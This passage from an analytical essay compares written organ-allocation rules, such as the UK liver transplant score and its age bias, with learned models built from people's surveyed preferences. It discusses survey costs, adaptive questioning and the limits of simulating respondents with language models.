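| Aged 65 | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain three times as many years in total but gets half the credit. Some people would put the older patient first because that patient's need is more urgent, but the score would then reward urgency even though it is presented as a measure of benefit.

The charities also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the formula predicts more benefit as patients get older. It predicted more benefit for some older patients who weren't ill enough to join the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. Independent simulations had already suggested that the score was too simple to predict the benefit for patients with the most common form of liver cancer.

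The score does not account for quality of life. This matters to the patients PSC Support represents, who have primary sclerosing cholangitis and are often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. They can spend years too ill to work without being close to death. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years for a liver.

NHS Blood and Transplant has made some corrections to the score, updating the estimates behind it in October 2022 and setting a factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in May 2023. The wider review's draft report went further. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to that report, the charity PSC Support backs the recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, let patients appeal, and provide a tool for calculating scores. It also complains that adjustments agreed earlier had waited more than five years to be implemented.

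The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the score who co-wrote the study on age, is now helping to lead the score's replacement.

### Whether publication speeds up detection

Publication did not lead to quick detection in either case. Medical journals printed the race factor for more than 20 years before transplant policy dropped it. Doctors could see it in laboratory reports that gave two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and most accepted it as a medical fact.

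The liver score was less open. The charities argue that its weights are unclear and its calculation needs independent review. Even when a formula with 28 inputs is public, its effect on a 30-year-old can go unnoticed. Outsiders still had enough detail to simulate the liver score, but the study on age appeared six years after the scheme began.

People seem to find bias sooner when they compare results by group. OPTN noticed within months that its new lung score had hurt patients with blood type O, because it was monitoring transplant rates from the start. Designers of learned models can monitor results in the same way without publishing a readable formula. They can also test a model on pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in age.

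Publishing the kidney equations helped more with the remedy, because hospitals could return to old blood tests, calculate when each patient would have qualified without the race factor, and restore the lost time. If a hospital had used a learned model and later replaced it, repairing the damage would have required the old model as well as the old records.

No virtual democracy has allocated organs for long enough for anyone to compare how quickly written rules and learned models can be corrected.

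### What it costs to ask people

How much work a bottom-up design takes depends on how many people the designers ask and how many questions each person answers. Studies differ widely on both.

| Study | People | Comparisons per person | Time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine data | 1,303,778 | About 14 | Unpaid visitors |
| Kidney exchange survey | 289 | 28 | Paid online workers |
| Pittsburgh food programme | 23 | From 40 to about 200 | A year of work with stakeholders |
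| Stability of kidney judgements | 52 analysed | Up to 600 | Up to ten sessions in two weeks |
| COVID-19 priorities | 193 analysed | 21 | $2.50 each, 6.5 minutes on average |

A designer with money for 6,000 answers could ask 60 people 100 questions each or 200 people 30 questions each. The first option gives a more accurate model of each person, as the tests on invented voters showed, but it leaves more people out.

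The COVID-19 study gathered preferences at low cost, but from an unrepresentative sample. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers recruited 250 online workers to compare policies for rationing critical care beds. The workers received $2.50 each, or at most $625 in total before fees. Of the 193 people whose answers the researchers kept, 82% were white, 61% were men and 78% were under 40. The policies gave patients priority partly by age, but only 6% of the sample were between 50 and 69, and nobody was from the older age group most at risk from the disease.

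Reweighting can correct part of such a skew. Suppose that people aged 50 or over make up 6 of 100 respondents but 40% of the population. Giving each of their answers about 10.4 times the weight of a younger person's restores the balance, but the result depends so heavily on six people that the survey is only about as precise as a random sample of 33. Reweighting also cannot represent people over 70 if none of them took part. To hear from them, the designers would have to pay for telephone calls, home visits or paper forms.

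### Choosing each question in light of the last answer

Adaptive questioning reduces the number of questions each person answers rather than the number of people asked. Suppose a single weight between 0 and 1 describes someone's priorities, and each comparison shows whether this weight is above or below some threshold. If the software always puts the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, ten answers shrink the range to 1/1,024 of its original size. Ten random thresholds would leave about a sixth of it on average.

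Johnston and colleagues tested a more elaborate method. They simulated 25 policies with British data from the first months of the pandemic and described each by 16 outcomes, including the years of life it saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups. Their software keeps every set of outcome weights that fits a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of those sets gives it, and recommends the policy with the highest guaranteed value. It then selects the next question as the one whose less helpful answer would raise that guaranteed value most.

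Each participant answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, and half of the group answered the random ones first. In the final question, they compared the policy recommended from their adaptive answers with the one recommended from their random answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the adaptive recommendation and 61 chose the other. This is a useful gain with no extra questions, but it doesn't show that either policy was anyone's favourite of the 25.

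The method can give a misleading result when an early answer is careless. In the example with one weight, suppose the true value is 0.2 and the person taps the wrong button on the first question. Every later question then concerns weights above 0.5, and the software's estimate ends up near 0.5. Allowing for inconsistent answers reduces the error, but it requires more questions or gives a less precise result.

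Adaptive questioning can also mislead when the model has the wrong form. Johnston and colleagues assumed that people value a policy by a weighted sum of its outcomes. Someone who mainly wants every age group to have at least an even chance of survival is applying a threshold, which no weighted sum can express exactly. Random questions might reveal the mismatch because they cover all kinds of cases. Adaptive questions concentrate on the cases the model treats as informative, so they may never test whether the model is right. Researchers can guard against this with little extra effort by adding a few random questions and checking how well the model predicts the answers.

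Choosing questions well also cannot make up for an outcome that nobody included. The COVID-19 policies described patients only by age because the researchers had no survival data by both age and race, so participants could not object to a policy that harmed one racial group.

### The years that a written policy takes

A written allocation policy costs far more than $625. A statistician worked on the United Kingdom's liver scheme from 2014, four years before it began, according to a witness statement to the Infected Blood Inquiry. The recent review took about another year. Charities gave patients a week to sign a joint response and submitted it in April 2025 with 103 signatures. In September, NHS Blood and Transplant presented the draft recommendations at two public webinars, one in the early evening for patients, families and the public. The implementation stage came later. In the United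 States, the lung score took effect almost three years after OPTN asked the public to compare criteria.

It would be unfair to compare these years with the price of an online survey, because the survey produced a set of preferences, while the policy process produced forecasts of who would live and die, a chance for patients to object, and the authority to act. A hospital that wanted to allocate livers with a learned model would need nearly all of this too. The Pittsburgh researchers spent a year with their stakeholders on a system that decided only where to send surplus food.

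Learned models have a clearer advantage when priorities change. Once the software exists, designers can collect new answers and refit a model in days, whereas patients in the United Kingdom waited years for agreed changes to their liver score. But a refitted model is a new policy, and if nobody consults the people it affects, the time saved comes from skipping the stage at which they could have objected.

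### Answers written by language models

The cheapest way to gather preferences is to simulate them with a language model. A designer can describe a person to the model, prompt it to predict that person's answers, and collect thousands of comparisons in an afternoon. Evidence from 2025 suggests that these predictions are least accurate for some of the people whom online surveys already miss, so simulation may not fill that gap.

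Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of an American panel from detailed information about each person, then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simpler characters based only on demographics were just as accurate. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. The twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

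Language models also make groups look too uniform. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members, and for some groups they were closer to what outsiders imagine the members think.

This uniformity could do great harm in a vote. Suppose that 60% of older patients want to prioritize urgency and 40% want to prioritize waiting time. If a model gives the most likely answer for every older patient it imitates, all of them will vote for urgency. A proportional rule then can't protect the 40%, because no ballot records their preference.

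Language models also have their own moral biases. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a hospital asked such a model whether to change its waiting list, the answer might depend more on the wording of the question than on the patients.

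Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies and may make fewer errors. But Kitch and Shah found that models differ in how closely they match people, so a designer's choice of model partly determines the answers.

Designers can use real answers to correct synthetic ones. Suppose that 60% of 10,000 synthetic patients favour urgency. The designers question 200 real patients and have the language model imitate the same 200. If 65% of the imitations favour urgency but only 50% of the real patients do, the synthetic answers overstate support by 15 points, and subtracting this from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 45%. The correction works only if the 200 are a fair sample of the patients, and correcting each group separately requires enough real people from each, so the designers still have to find and pay the people who are hardest to reach.

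Synthetic answers are safer for work that doesn't require anyone's real opinion. A designer can use them to find confusing questions, or to check that the software runs, before asking people for their time.
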